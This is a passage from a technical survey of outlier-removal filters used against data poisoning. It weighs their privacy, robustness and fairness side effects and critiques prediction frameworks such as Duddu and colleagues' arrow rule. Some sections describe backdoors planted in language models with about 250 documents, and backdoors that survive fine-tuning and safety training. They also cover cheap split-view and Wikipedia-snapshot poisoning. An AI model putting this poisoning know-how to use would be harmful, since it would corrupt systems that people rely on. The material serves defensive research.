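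Fitting the filter to trusted data can also expose that data. In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) studied developers who use a small private dataset to choose similar public records, then train only on the public ones. The choice of public records can still reveal the private ones. One common method scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image, so an attacker who sees the scores can often work out which private image produced them. Wahdany and colleagues also attacked the list of chosen images, and they attacked the final model by planting a few marked images in the public data. A method that averages over all the private records leaked less, unless there were few private records. A developer who fits an outlier filter to a small set of real patients' records should expect a similar problem.

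### Differential privacy as the alternative

Carlini and colleagues conclude that removing records is unlikely to protect privacy without a formal guarantee. Differential privacy avoids the onion effect because its guarantee holds for every possible dataset, including the one left after other people withdraw their records.

It also limits LiRA directly. In the definition given earlier, let $O$ be the set of models for which the attacker would answer "member". The probability of getting such a model is the true-positive rate if the record was in the data and the false-positive rate if it wasn't, so

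$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta .$$

With differentially private training at $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, no attack with a false-positive rate of 0.01% can identify more than 0.027% of members, whatever the developer deletes. At $\varepsilon = 8$, a common choice in research, the limit rises to about 30%, far above the 0.6% that LiRA identified after removal without differential privacy. Training at $\varepsilon = 8$ may still protect members well in practice, but the guarantee is too weak to establish that.

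Filtering data before differentially private training can break the privacy guarantee. The guarantee covers a change of one record in the filtered data, but adding one record to the original data can make the filter delete several others. In the attack with eight altered copies, the filter removes at least seven of them when the target is present. For $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ then rises from about 2.7 to at least $e^{7}$, or about 1,100. The developer therefore has to include the filter in the privacy calculation. Wahdany and colleagues found that differentially private versions of the selection methods they studied greatly reduced the leaks.

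The main drawback of differential privacy is lower accuracy. Hassanpour and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model was 92.3% accurate without differential privacy, 81.1% at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 45.9% at $\varepsilon = 1$. The loss can also be uneven. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, private training reduced average precision, a measure of how well the model detects an attribute, by about 9 points for attributes found mostly in one gender and by 7.4 points for the others.

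Hu and colleagues found a much larger accuracy gap between classes in their most unbalanced version of CIFAR-10. With $\varepsilon$ about 3, accuracy stayed above 90% for the largest class but fell to almost zero for most of the others. Most of the loss was in the mid-sized classes, because even the non-private model classified only 3.5% of the smallest class correctly. A small class has too few records to outweigh the noise added in private training.

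They also report that rare classes remained far more exposed under private training, with LiRA identifying 12.6% of members in the smallest class and 0.13% in the largest. This evidence isn't convincing, because random guessing would identify about 17% of the members in a class with five members and five non-members. The privacy guarantee would also have ruled out a detection rate above about 1.6% if the false-positive rate had really been 0.1%. The loss of accuracy harms rare groups, but these figures don't show that their privacy protection failed.

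Developers have looked for options between deleting exposed records and applying full differential privacy. Carlini and colleagues explain that adding copies of an exposed record doesn't help, because the attacker then has to tell two copies from none, which is easier than telling one from none. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) proposes keeping the exposed records but adjusting their weight in training and the amount of noise according to how vulnerable they are. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* describes a proposal of this kind that clearly reduced the risk on one benchmark without much loss of accuracy. However, its developers measured the reduction with the same attack they had used to choose the records, so a different attack might reveal more remaining risk.

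Pretraining is currently the best way to reduce the accuracy lost to differential privacy. When Hu and colleagues started from a large pretrained model and trained only its final classifier privately, accuracy on the smallest class was 93% with $\varepsilon$ still about 3. The privacy guarantee then covers only the data used to train that classifier. The method also relies on the pretrained model having already learned useful features for the rare group, which is likely for the everyday objects in CIFAR-10 but much less certain for patients with a rare disease.

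## Can tail length predict the side effects?

Testing a filter for every possible side effect takes many experiments, so predicting the results would save developers time. Duddu and colleagues propose a rule that makes these predictions from properties of the data, the training process or the model that matter to both a defence and an attack. For outlier removal, they list only one such property, tail length. Predictions based on it are right for some side effects and wrong for others, including the effect on poisoning.

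### How the arrow rule works

The framework covers seven defences and eight risks. Duddu and colleagues conjecture that most side effects come from memorisation and overfitting, which they measure as the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. They list eight factors that influence memorisation and overfitting: the size of the training set, its tail length, the number of input attributes, the model's reliance on patterns that also hold in other data, the smoothness of the loss, how clearly the model's outputs differ between datasets, groups or models, the distance from training records to the class boundary, and the size of the model.

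An arrow links each defence or risk to each factor that matters to it. An up arrow (+1) means that the two rise together, and a down arrow (−1) means that one falls as the other rises. The rule multiplies them:

$$\text{predicted change in risk} = a(\text{defence}, \text{factor}) \times a(\text{factor}, \text{risk}) .$$

A result of +1 means the defence is expected to increase the risk. If shared factors give conflicting results, the developer uses expert judgement to decide which one dominates, then checks the answer by experiment. Duddu and colleagues offer the rule as a guide to forming conjectures because they think the factors interact in ways too complicated for an exact algorithm.

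They tested the rule on two new cases, neither of which involved tail length. In one, they asked whether training a model to treat demographic groups alike would make data reconstruction harder. In this attack, someone tries to recover a person's confidential details from the model's output. Fairness training makes outputs differ less between groups (−1), and reconstruction is easier when they differ more (+1), so the rule predicts a lower risk. On census data with ten attributes per person, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted. With 20 or 30 attributes, the error hardly changed, which they had also expected because extra attributes make reconstruction hard anyway.

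### One arrow and seven predictions

Outlier removal has a single up arrow, to tail length. Seven of the eight risks also have an up arrow to tail length, so the rule predicts that removal increases all seven. Duddu and colleagues link the eighth, model theft, only to model size.

The table compares these predictions with their own survey of published evidence. The third column shows what the rule would predict if the arrow for outlier removal pointed down.

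| Risk | Prediction | Prediction with the arrow reversed | Published evidence in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | rises | falls | falls |
| Evasion | rises | falls | falls |
| Membership inference | rises | falls | rises |
| Attribute inference | rises | falls | rises |
| Discrimination | rises | falls | rises |
| Data reconstruction | rises | falls | none |
| Distribution inference | rises | falls | none |
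| Model theft | no prediction | no prediction | none |

The rule is right in three of the five cases with evidence. One of its mistakes is to predict that a defence against poisoning makes poisoning worse. Reversing the rule's direction would correct that mistake but make it wrong in the three cases it now gets right. Because the rule uses only one factor and links every risk to it in the same direction, it predicts the same change for all seven risks, so it can't match evidence that some rise and others fall.

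The evidence for evasion is weak because it concerns detectors that reject unusual inputs, not filters that delete training records. Leaving it out would raise the score to three out of four. But two of the three correct predictions are not independent tests, because each mostly repeats a finding used to build the rule. Duddu and colleagues cite the onion effect paper both for the arrow between tail length and membership inference and as evidence that outlier removal increases membership inference. They also cite a single paper, by Jayaraman and Evans, for both claims about attribute inference.

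A single arrow also doesn't show which records are affected. In the onion experiment, removing outliers made membership inference less successful over the whole dataset but more successful against the records that remained. Duddu and colleagues count this as an increase in risk, though they describe the risk only as "arguably worse".

### A condition for success is not an effect

The main problem is that the arrows stand for two different kinds of relationship. The arrow for fairness training stands for an effect of the training, which changes the model's outputs. The arrow for outlier removal stands for a condition under which the defence works well. Duddu and colleagues explain that a longer tail contains more memorised outliers, which makes them easier to detect. They don't claim that removing outliers lengthens the tail.

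Multiplying the arrows makes sense if the defence changes the factor and the factor then changes the risk. It can fail if the factor merely helps the defence work. For example, suppose a developer runs the same filter on two datasets:

| | Short tail | Long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outliers the filter detects | 60% | 90% |
| Members an attacker finds before removal | 2% | 10% |
| Members an attacker finds after removal | 1% | 6% |

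In these invented figures, the filter works better on the long-tailed dataset, which is also more exposed to membership inference. Because both are higher with the longer tail, the rule predicts that removing outliers increases exposure. Removal actually reduced exposure in both datasets, and the prediction fails because the rule treats a difference between datasets as an effect of the filter.

Even the claim that removal works better with a long tail depends on what the removal is meant to achieve. A long tail may help a filter find outliers, but Duddu and colleagues also argue that it makes planted records harder to notice. The second effect matters more for a poisoning defence, and it would justify a down arrow. The only source they cite for the up arrow is *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022), which, as its title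 indicates, is about detecting inputs from outside the training distribution. That is a different task from deleting planted records.

### The framework counts classes, but filters delete records

Even if the arrow did describe an effect, its direction would depend on how the developer measured the tail. Duddu and colleagues measure it by class sizes. The filter in the earlier example of a head class and a tail class lengthened the tail by that measure, which would support an up arrow, but shortened the tail of individual records, which would support a down arrow.

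Class sizes explain little of the onion experiment's result. The effect appeared on CIFAR-10, whose classes are all the same size, and it depended on a few similar images making each other less exposed. To predict which records will become exposed, a developer would need to know which records resemble each other, and class sizes don't show that.

Dataset size, another factor in the framework, doesn't explain the effect on privacy either, because Carlini and colleagues ruled out the smaller dataset as the cause of the onion effect. Dataset size would still give the right prediction for a plausible causal reason, since removal always makes the training set smaller and Duddu and colleagues report that models trained on less data are more open to membership inference.

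### How the framework's authors explain the exceptions

Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule fails for evasion and poisoning. They argue that it fails because outlier removal has too few factors for a confident prediction and tail length isn't a dominant one. They consider a factor dominant if attacks exploit it directly. Evasion and poisoning exploit the smoothness of the loss and the distance to the class boundary, while most privacy attacks exploit differences in the model's outputs. The framework doesn't link outlier removal to any of these factors.

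This is a fair explanation of why the rule fails, but the correct predictions for membership inference, attribute inference and discrimination also depend on tail length alone. Without the published evidence, a developer could not tell which of the seven predictions to trust.

That matters for data reconstruction and distribution inference, where the survey found no evidence. Duddu and colleagues expect outlier removal to increase both. For reconstruction, they reason by analogy with the onion effect: if a model trained without its outliers memorises other records instead, an attacker may be able to recover those. This argument is plausible and doesn't need the arrow rule. (Their text names dataset size as the shared factor, but their table links outlier removal only to tail length, so this is probably a slip.)

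Distribution inference means working out a property of the whole training set, such as the share of women in it. Duddu and colleagues argue that a filter will mostly delete minority records, which makes datasets with different proportions easier to tell apart. Suppose one dataset has 500 women and 500 men, and another has 100 women and 900 men. If the filter deletes 5% of each group in the first dataset, women still make up 50% of it. If it deletes 20% of the women and 5% of the men in the second, the share of women falls from 10% to 8.6%. The gap between the datasets grows only from 40 percentage points to 41.4. Duddu and colleagues also cite evidence that adding outliers makes distribution inference easier, but that gives little reason to expect that removing them will too.

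### A test on stolen models

Later experiments have filled some of the gaps. In model theft by extraction, an attacker sends inputs to a model and trains a copy on its outputs. Waheed and colleagues used their *AMULET* library to test whether outlier removal makes extraction easier. They deleted between 10% and 40% of the training records, retrained the model and then ran the attack. They mainly measured fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the copy gives the same output as the original.

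Each cell in the table gives the results with 0%, 10% and 40% of records removed. FMNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and CENSUS is used to predict people's incomes.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the original | Fidelity of the copy | Both models right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.7%, 75.4%, 70.5% | 86.5%, 84.7%, 83.6% | 77.7%, 70.2%, 65.4% |
| FMNIST | 83.5%, 79.2%, 75.2% | 92.9%, 90.6%, 88.8% | 80.3%, 75.7%, 70.9% |
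| CENSUS | 84.6%, 81.8%, 77.6% | 99.1%, 98.9%, 99.0% | 84.1%, 81.2%, 77.1% |

Waheed and colleagues conclude that outlier removal has no meaningful effect on model theft, counting changes of less than five percentage points as insignificant. Fidelity fell by about four points on FMNIST, well beyond the variation between runs, but this is small compared with the loss of accuracy. The attacker still gets a close copy of the model, although the model itself is less accurate.

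Waheed and colleagues define "correct fidelity", shown in the last column, as how often the two models are right when they agree. But the published figures for this experiment match the share of all test inputs that both models classified correctly. On CENSUS, for instance, the models disagreed on 0.88% of inputs. With only two classes, exactly one model was right on each of those, so both were right on (84.60 + 84.56 − 0.88) / 2 = 84.14% of inputs, which is the published figure. The stated definition would give about 84.9%.

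### Which records did the experiment remove?

It is also unclear whether the deleted records were outliers. Waheed and colleagues scored each record by its Shapley value, which measures how much the record helps a classifier:

$$\text{value}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\, v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \,\big] .$$

Here the training records arrive in random order, $S$ is the set that arrived before record $i$, and $v(S)$ is the accuracy on held-out data of a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses only the records in $S$. Nearest-neighbour classifiers make the values quick to compute.

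Suppose the held-out data is a single picture of a frog, and three training records arrive one at a time. The closest to the picture is a correctly labelled frog, the next is a frog mislabelled "deer", and the furthest is another correctly labelled frog. The classifier copies the label of the closest record that has arrived, and scores zero before any have. Each record's value is the change in score when it arrives, averaged over the six possible orders. From closest to furthest, the values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The mislabelled frog has a negative value because it can only lower the score, so a developer cleaning the data would start by deleting the records with the lowest values.

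Waheed and colleagues describe their method as removing the least influential records. But when they discuss the results, they say that accuracy fell because the Shapley values identify the *most* influential records, and that removing those can do damage.

The results fit the second description better. On CIFAR-10, removing the first 10% of records lowered accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, and removing the next 30% lowered it by only another 4.9. If the least useful records had gone first, the first cut should have done little harm and later ones more. The first cut was also the most damaging on FMNIST and CENSUS, but not on the fourth dataset, LFW, a set of face photographs. For comparison, when Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 20% of CIFAR-10 and trained adversarially on the rest, ordinary accuracy fell by only 2.5 points.

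This isn't conclusive, because a rare but correct record surrounded by records of another class can also have a low value, and deleting many of those would reduce accuracy too. But if the experiment removed the most useful records, it did roughly the opposite of what a poisoning filter is meant to do. The experiment also lacked a comparison with random deletion, which would have shown how much of the change came from having less data.

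Waheed and colleagues also tested a prediction that does use tail length, this time for adversarial training. A long tail makes adversarial training less effective (−1) and attribute inference easier (+1), so the rule predicts that adversarial training reduces attribute inference. A second factor, the model's reliance on stable patterns, gives the same prediction, although Duddu and colleagues thought differences in the model's outputs between groups might matter more. On CENSUS, the strongest adversarial training slightly increased the attack's accuracy, from 58.6% to 60.6% for race and from 65.1% to 67.4% for sex, where guessing gives 50%. The results on LFW were mixed. Waheed and colleagues found no consistent effect in either direction.

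### The stage and order of defences also matter

In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs defences in sequence to study how they affect one another. They tried more than 700 combinations of 11 defences. Every run used the same type of small image network and the same dataset, CIFAR-10, so the dataset's tail was the same at the start of each run.

The experiments included two outlier defences. One is a filter that assumes 10% of the training records are outliers and deletes them before training. The other is applied after training and prunes neurons that seem to be involved in a backdoor, without deleting any records. Combining the filter with adversarial training improved the scores for both defences by more than 5%. Combining neuron pruning with adversarial training made at least one score worse.

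The improvement in robust accuracy agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that adversarial training can benefit from removing hard images. The improvement in the filter's score is harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues measure outlier defences by either attack success rate or AUROC, and use AUROC for this filter. But the filter finishes before adversarial training begins, so the training can't change which records it flagged.

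The order of defences sometimes mattered when the developer also watermarked the model. The watermark is a backdoor that the owner plants on purpose, so that the model gives a secret answer to images with a certain mark. This helps to prove that a suspected copy is stolen. Sharma and colleagues marked 10% of the training images. When they used only the filter and the watermark, the order made no difference. When they added adversarial training, the watermark was more than 5% easier to detect if the filter ran first, probably because a filter that runs second deletes some of the marked images and adversarial training then weakens what is left of the watermark.

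Some of the smaller effects in the study may be noise. Sharma and colleagues count any change above 2% as interference, but when reproducing published results they accept differences of up to 3% as normal variation between runs. Most of the changes described here are above 5%, though they come from one dataset and one filter.

### A rule based on how the defences work

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, take a different approach to prediction that doesn't use tail length. Their method, Def\Con, asks whether one defence will undo another:

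1. If both defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training), they conflict if the later one changes the whole model or every record. Otherwise they are compatible.
2. If they act at different stages, they conflict if the earlier defence relies on a weakness that the later one removes. Otherwise they are compatible.

A backdoor-based watermark conflicts with later adversarial training, for example, because adversarial training weakens backdoors. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan checked the method against eight combinations from earlier research, and it predicted seven correctly. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on compatible and conflicting combinations, was 90% on these eight and 86% on 30 combinations they tested themselves. A simpler rule, that defences are compatible whenever they act at different stages, scored 40% and 36%.

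Def\Con probably does better than the arrow rule because its questions are about what each defence changes. But the two are only loosely comparable, since Def\Con predicts whether two defences work together, while the arrow rule predicts how a defence affects an unrelated risk. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan also left out filters that delete training records, reasoning that attackers can get past them. The poisoning defences they evaluated were fine-tuning and neuron pruning, so the 86% isn't direct evidence about outlier removal as defined here.

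Def\Con also failed on one of the pairs that Sharma and colleagues studied, adversarial training followed by pruning. It predicts that a developer can safely prune neurons after adversarial training, because adversarial training doesn't rely on a weakness. Sharma and colleagues report that Duddu, Zhang and Asokan's own experiments found a conflict, and that *Landseer* found one too. Pruning may remove neurons that the model needs to resist evasion, and Def\Con doesn't check for this when defences act at different stages.

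Def\Con splits larger combinations of defences into pairs and reports a conflict if any pair conflicts. This can't detect cases like the filter and the watermark, whose order mattered only when a third defence was present.

None of these experiments varied the length of the tail, so it may still have some predictive value. A direct test would use datasets of the same size with different degrees of class imbalance. Researchers would run the same filter on each dataset, compare the results with deleting the same number of records at random, and measure every risk separately for common and rare classes. They would also need to report how the filter changed the tail by class, by subpopulation and by record.

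## How should a deployer decide what to remove?

A deployer is the organisation that puts a model into use. What it should remove depends mostly on how much poison the data contains and how much the model relies on the genuine records that a filter would also delete. The deployer can't rely on tail length to predict the side effects of removing outliers. The terminology by Vassilev and colleagues, published by the US standards institute NIST (2025), catalogues attacks and defences but deliberately doesn't cover how organisations should make decisions about them.

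### Most of what a filter deletes is genuine

Suppose a training set has 100,000 records, of which 500 are poisoned. A filter deletes the 5,000 records with the highest outlier scores and catches 450 of the poisoned ones, or 90%. The other 4,550 deleted records, 91% of the total, are genuine. The filter flags fewer than 5% of genuine records, but there are 199 genuine records for every poisoned one, so even this low error rate removes about ten times as many genuine records as poisoned ones.

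Suppose that 2,000 of the genuine records belong to a minority group and the filter flags 30% of them. The group loses 600 records and shrinks from 2.0% of the genuine data to 1.5%. Deleting 5,000 records at random would have removed only about 100 of the group's records.

The table compares this case with one where poison is ten times rarer. In both cases, the filter deletes 5,000 records and catches 90% of the poison.

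| | 500 poisoned records | 50 poisoned records |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records deleted | 450 | 45 |
| Genuine records deleted | 4,550 | 4,955 |
| Genuine share of deletions | 91% | 99.1% |
| Genuine records lost per poisoned record deleted | about 10 | about 110 |
| Minority records deleted | 600 | 600 |
| Poisoned records left | 50 | 5 |

The minority group loses as much as before, while the filter removes a tenth as much poison. That suggests deleting less when poison is rare, but the last row also matters, because an attack may need a minimum number of records to work. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in language models worked with 250 documents and failed with 100. Cutting 500 records to 50 would defeat an attack like that, while cutting 50 to 5 would achieve nothing. Waheed and colleagues' backdoor worked with 67 records but rarely with six. Cutting 50 to 5 would probably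 help a lot against that attack, and cutting 500 to 50 might help much less.

### Setting the threshold

If each poisoned record does a similar amount of harm, there is a simple rule. Let $p$ be the probability that a record with a given score is poisoned, $b$ the harm prevented by deleting a poisoned record, and $c$ the harm done by deleting a genuine one. Deleting records with that score is worthwhile if

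$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c .$$

The rule applies to the records near the threshold and not to the average deletion. Suppose the filter in the example finds most of the poison early:

| Records, from the highest score down | Poisoned | Genuine | Genuine records lost per poisoned record |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 350 | 650 | about 2 |
| Next 1,000 | 70 | 930 | about 13 |
| Next 3,000 | 30 | 2,970 | 99 |

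The table shows that a developer who thinks a poisoned record does 20 times as much harm as the loss of a genuine one would do better to stop at 2,000 deletions than to make all 5,000. Although the average over all 5,000 is 10 genuine records lost for each poisoned one removed, the last 3,000 deletions remove only 30 more poisoned records and lose about 100 genuine ones for each. Those deletions could still be worthwhile if the attack needs, say, 60 poisoned records to work, because stopping at 2,000 leaves 80 in the data and continuing leaves 50.

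The value of $c$ also varies between records, and a single threshold doesn't account for this. A duplicate of a common record is worth almost nothing, while the only example of a rare disease may be worth more than hundreds of ordinary records.

In practice, a developer won't know $p$ but can estimate it by having people check a random sample of the flagged records. In a sample of 100 from the 5,000, reviewers should find about nine poisoned records if the data contains 500, and about one if it contains 50. Finding none wouldn't prove the data clean, because even if 3% of the flagged records were poisoned, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. The estimate also assumes that reviewers can recognise the poison, which isn't always true.

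The other evidence about $p$ is who can add to the data. Cinà and colleagues cite a survey in which poisoning was industry's largest concern about deploying machine learning, but NIST considers such attacks difficult to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. All the real incidents NIST describes involved systems that kept learning from data the public could send them.

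### Spam and fraud filters

In one of those incidents, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam classifier, so that they could later send malicious emails undetected. In another, attackers submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, and caused it to misclassify the family.

Deletion makes most sense in this setting, because poison may be common and new genuine data arrives every day to replace what the filter removes. But the outlier score has to suit the attack. A nearest-neighbour filter tends to miss tight groups like the VirusTotal samples, and removing exact duplicates wouldn't have caught them either. NIST also reports that spectral signatures and a clustering filter failed against a backdoor planted in malware classifiers using correctly labelled files.

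Checking labels would also have missed an early attack on spam filters that NIST describes. The planted emails were correctly labelled as spam, but they contained long sequences of words from legitimate emails, so a filter trained on them learned to block legitimate mail.

The first few examples of a new scam are also outliers, so a fraud model trained without them will learn to detect the scam later. A developer could instead hold unusual new records back for a few days, have someone look at a sample, and retrain once it is clearer what they are.

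The speed of a change in a model's performance is only a rough clue to whether an attack caused it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, suggests that slow changes are more likely to come from ordinary drift in the data, and abrupt ones from an attack. But an attacker who knows this rule can add poison slowly, and a new product or a public holiday can change genuine traffic overnight. The guidance also recommends validating the model again whenever new data goes into it, which is more useful. If the new version fails, the developer can keep running the old one.

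### Medical models

In medicine, by contrast, removing outliers usually does more harm than good. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 patient records, 40 of them from people with a rare disease that the model is supposed to recognise. If a filter flags 30% of those 40 records, it deletes 12 of them. And if only a few trusted staff can add records, there may be no poison at all, in which case all 5,000 records the filter deletes are genuine.

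NIST notes that researchers have developed poisoning attacks on healthcare data, but a hospital can use controls that a public email service can't. Access controls limit who can change a record. The NSA recommends that an organisation digitally sign the original data and that anyone who later changes the data sign the change. The signature would then identify who added a planted record, even if the record looked ordinary.

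The filter is still useful for finding mistakes, provided a clinician reviews the flagged records before anyone deletes them. Some will have a wrong diagnosis or a scan filed under the wrong patient, which the hospital should correct. Others will be the unusual cases that are most useful for training. If there isn't enough time to check all 5,000, the hospital could start with the rare diseases and leave the other flagged records in the data.

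Privacy is another reason for caution, because deleting 12 of the 40 patients might make the other 28 easier to identify. According to NIST, the first membership inference attacks were on genomic data. The evidence against automatic deletion here comes from experiments with photographs of everyday objects, birds and faces, where small groups lost accuracy or became easier to identify. Medical data could behave differently, but a hospital would need a good reason to assume that it does.

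### Language models trained on web text

The base-rate problem is most extreme for a developer who trains a language model from scratch. Suppose 250 of a billion training documents are planted. A filter that deletes 5% of the data and catches 90% of the poison removes 225 planted documents and nearly 50 million genuine ones, or about 222,000 genuine documents for each planted one. Developers already discard a lot of web text for quality reasons, so this loss might be acceptable. The bigger problem is that poison written in fluent prose may not score as unusual. NIST warns that finding poison in a large training corpus may be very difficult, and the NSA calls filtering at this scale a "best-effort endeavor".

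Planting poisoned data can be cheap. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, so the contents can change after the curator has checked them. An attacker can buy expired domains on the list and replace what they host, which the NSA calls split-view poisoning. The agency estimates that an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M, a dataset of captioned images. Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it releases snapshots twice a month at known times. An attacker can make edits just before a snapshot and have them recorded before anyone reverts them. The NSA's guidance cites an analysis estimating that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia is exposed to this.

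Both attacks can be defended against without judging whether a document looks unusual. For a list of web addresses, the curator can publish a cryptographic hash of each item, a short code that changes if the content does, and the developer can discard anything that no longer matches. Wikipedia could randomise the order in which it records pages, or freeze edits long enough for people to review them. These defences are no more likely to exclude a rare but genuine page than a common one.

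An ordinary web crawl has no earlier, trusted version to compare with, so the NSA recommends consensus, such as trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. But the rule also removes most of the tail by design, since a description of a village festival or a text in a language with few speakers may appear on only one site. It also interferes with deduplication, which the same guidance recommends, unless the developer counts the websites before deleting the copies.

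Fine-tuning uses much less data, so people can check a larger share of it, and the best recent filters have worked well on it in tests. The remaining danger is a backdoor in the model itself. Cinà and colleagues point out that developers who fine-tune a model often download it from a source they can't verify, and that others send their data to an outside company that does all the training. Filtering the data won't remove a backdoor that is already in the downloaded model or that the company adds. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and safety training.

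A deployer in this position has to rely on the supplier. The NSA suggests asking the supplier to certify formally that a model or dataset contains no known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known problems, it is better evidence of the supplier's care than of the absence of poison. The NSA also advises organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled data for now.

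### Alternatives to deletion

*Human review* keeps genuine records that a filter would lose, but it is slow. If five people each spend ten seconds on each of the 5,000 flagged records, as they might for simple photographs, the work takes about 69 hours in total. Specialists reading medical scans would take far longer. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing websites that passes uncertain cases to security analysts. Researchers examined 4,600 of these cases and found 100 that attackers had altered to fool the model. These were inputs to a finished model, not training records, but they suggest how much innocent material reviewers have to check. Most of the alterations were simple, such as cropping or blurring. The NSA warns that people may not notice subtler changes that still affect what a model learns.

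*Relabelling* can do more than deletion. If a reviewer changes the label of a doctored horse picture from "airplane" back to "horse", the picture no longer teaches the backdoor and instead helps teach the model that the white square doesn't indicate an airplane. But relabelling requires a clear correct label. In the checks by Northcutt and colleagues, workers agreed on a replacement for only about half of the bad ImageNet labels and a third of those in CIFAR-10. Relabelling also doesn't help against poison whose labels are already correct.

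*Down-weighting* keeps a suspicious record but makes it count for less in training. The table shows different weights applied to the 5,000 flagged records from the first example.

| Weight of flagged records | Effective number of poisoned records | Effective size of the minority group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (deletion) | 50 | 1,400 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1,460 |
| 0.5 | 275 | 1,700 |
| 1 (no filter) | 500 | 2,000 |

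If a deployer down-weights outliers instead of removing them, a low weight does little for the minority group, and a high weight restores much of the poison's effect. Down-weighting may be more useful for a record that is the only one of its kind, because a model might still learn something from it at a low weight. A large network that trains for long enough may also learn the poison at a low weight, so this needs testing. NIST lists a related method, the trimmed loss, which leaves the worst-fitting records out of the loss during training. The developer doesn't have to choose these records in advance, but rare records are still hard to tell from bad ones.

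*Provenance checks* record where data came from and who has changed it. They require storage and administration, and hash checks also discard pages that their owners have edited for innocent reasons. A hash only shows that a record hasn't changed since the curator made the hash, so it can't detect earlier poisoning. Provenance records are also useful after an attack. NIST describes poison forensics, a method that traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training records responsible. If the developer also knows who supplied those records, they can delete that supplier's data and keep the rest.

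*Collecting more rare data* deals with the shortage that makes deletion harmful. In the earlier example of owls at night, an attacker added 100 pictures labelled "cat" to 50 genuine ones. Another 200 correctly labelled owls would put the false labels in the minority. The new pictures may be expensive or impossible to find, and the developer has to check that an attacker didn't plant them too.

Adding data of any kind is a weaker remedy. If there are few poisoned records, the NSA suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers them and the model "forgets" them. Later experiments cast doubt on this advice. Souly and colleagues found that much larger amounts of clean data hardly weakened their backdoors, and Clarke and colleagues found that clean data could even strengthen one. The NSA guidance also mentions making altered copies of existing records, but doing this to the whole dataset copies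 the poison too and leaves the proportions the same.

### What to measure after every removal

To measure the effect of removing records, a developer needs to compare three models: one trained on all the data, one trained on the filtered data, and one trained after deleting the same number of records at random. The third shows how much of any change comes from having less data. The developer should also have the other planned defences in place, because they can alter the results.

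| Measurement | How to do it |
|---|---|
| Deletion rate by group | Count deleted records by class and by any known subpopulation, before training |
| Accuracy by group | Report the worst-off group as well as the average, on test data that has not gone through the filter |
| Attack success | Plant test poison in a copy of the data, in several amounts, including some designed to pass the filter |
| Evasion robustness | Find the smallest change that fools the model on each input, and compare common and rare inputs |
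| Membership risk | Attack only the records that remain, at a low false-positive rate, and compare with their risk before the removal |

The rule about test data matters because filtering both the training and test sets would remove the rare inputs that the model can no longer handle from the test set, so the test results would not show the damage.

Measuring accuracy on a small group also requires a large test set. If the minority group makes up 2% of a test set of 10,000, it has 200 test records. With accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so a developer could easily miss a three-point loss. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 1,500 test records from that group.

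Sharma and colleagues pair each kind of risk with a standard metric. For bias they use demographic parity, which compares how often each group receives a positive decision. Demographic parity isn't enough for this purpose. Suppose half of the people in each of two groups should be approved for a loan. A model that is always correct for one group and approves a random half of the other has perfect demographic parity, even though it makes the wrong decision for about half of the second group.

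NIST advises anyone proposing a defence to test attack success by trying to break it, because many defences have looked strong until someone attacked them properly. It also recommends measuring all the properties together and comparing defences on a single plot. This can rule out some thresholds. If deleting 2% of the data stops the attack as well as deleting 5% and is better on every other measure, there is no reason to delete 5%. If each threshold is better on some measure, the deployer has to choose which harm matters more. A membership audit done before the removal is no longer valid, because deletion changes who is exposed.

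### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in employment, education and credit assessment, and in products such as medical devices. Two of its articles are relevant to deciding what to remove.

The European Commission's text of *Article 10* requires training, validation and testing data to suit the system's intended purpose, to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", to be complete and free of errors. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people the system will be used on. Developers must examine it for biases and gaps, and their data management must cover cleaning and labelling. The Commission's own summary shortens the data requirements to "representative, and free of errors", which sounds stricter than the law.

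The European Commission's text of *Article 15*, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, altered inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. A filter that reduces poisoning but makes the model easier to fool or compromises patients' privacy could therefore help meet one requirement while undermining another. Developers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but a single average could hide lower accuracy for a small group.

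*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit assessment. The requirements apply from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of this second group, so the later date would probably apply to the hospital model.

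An ordinary spam filter is unlikely to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. General-purpose language models have separate rules, including Article 55 for those that pose systemic risk. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses Article 55.

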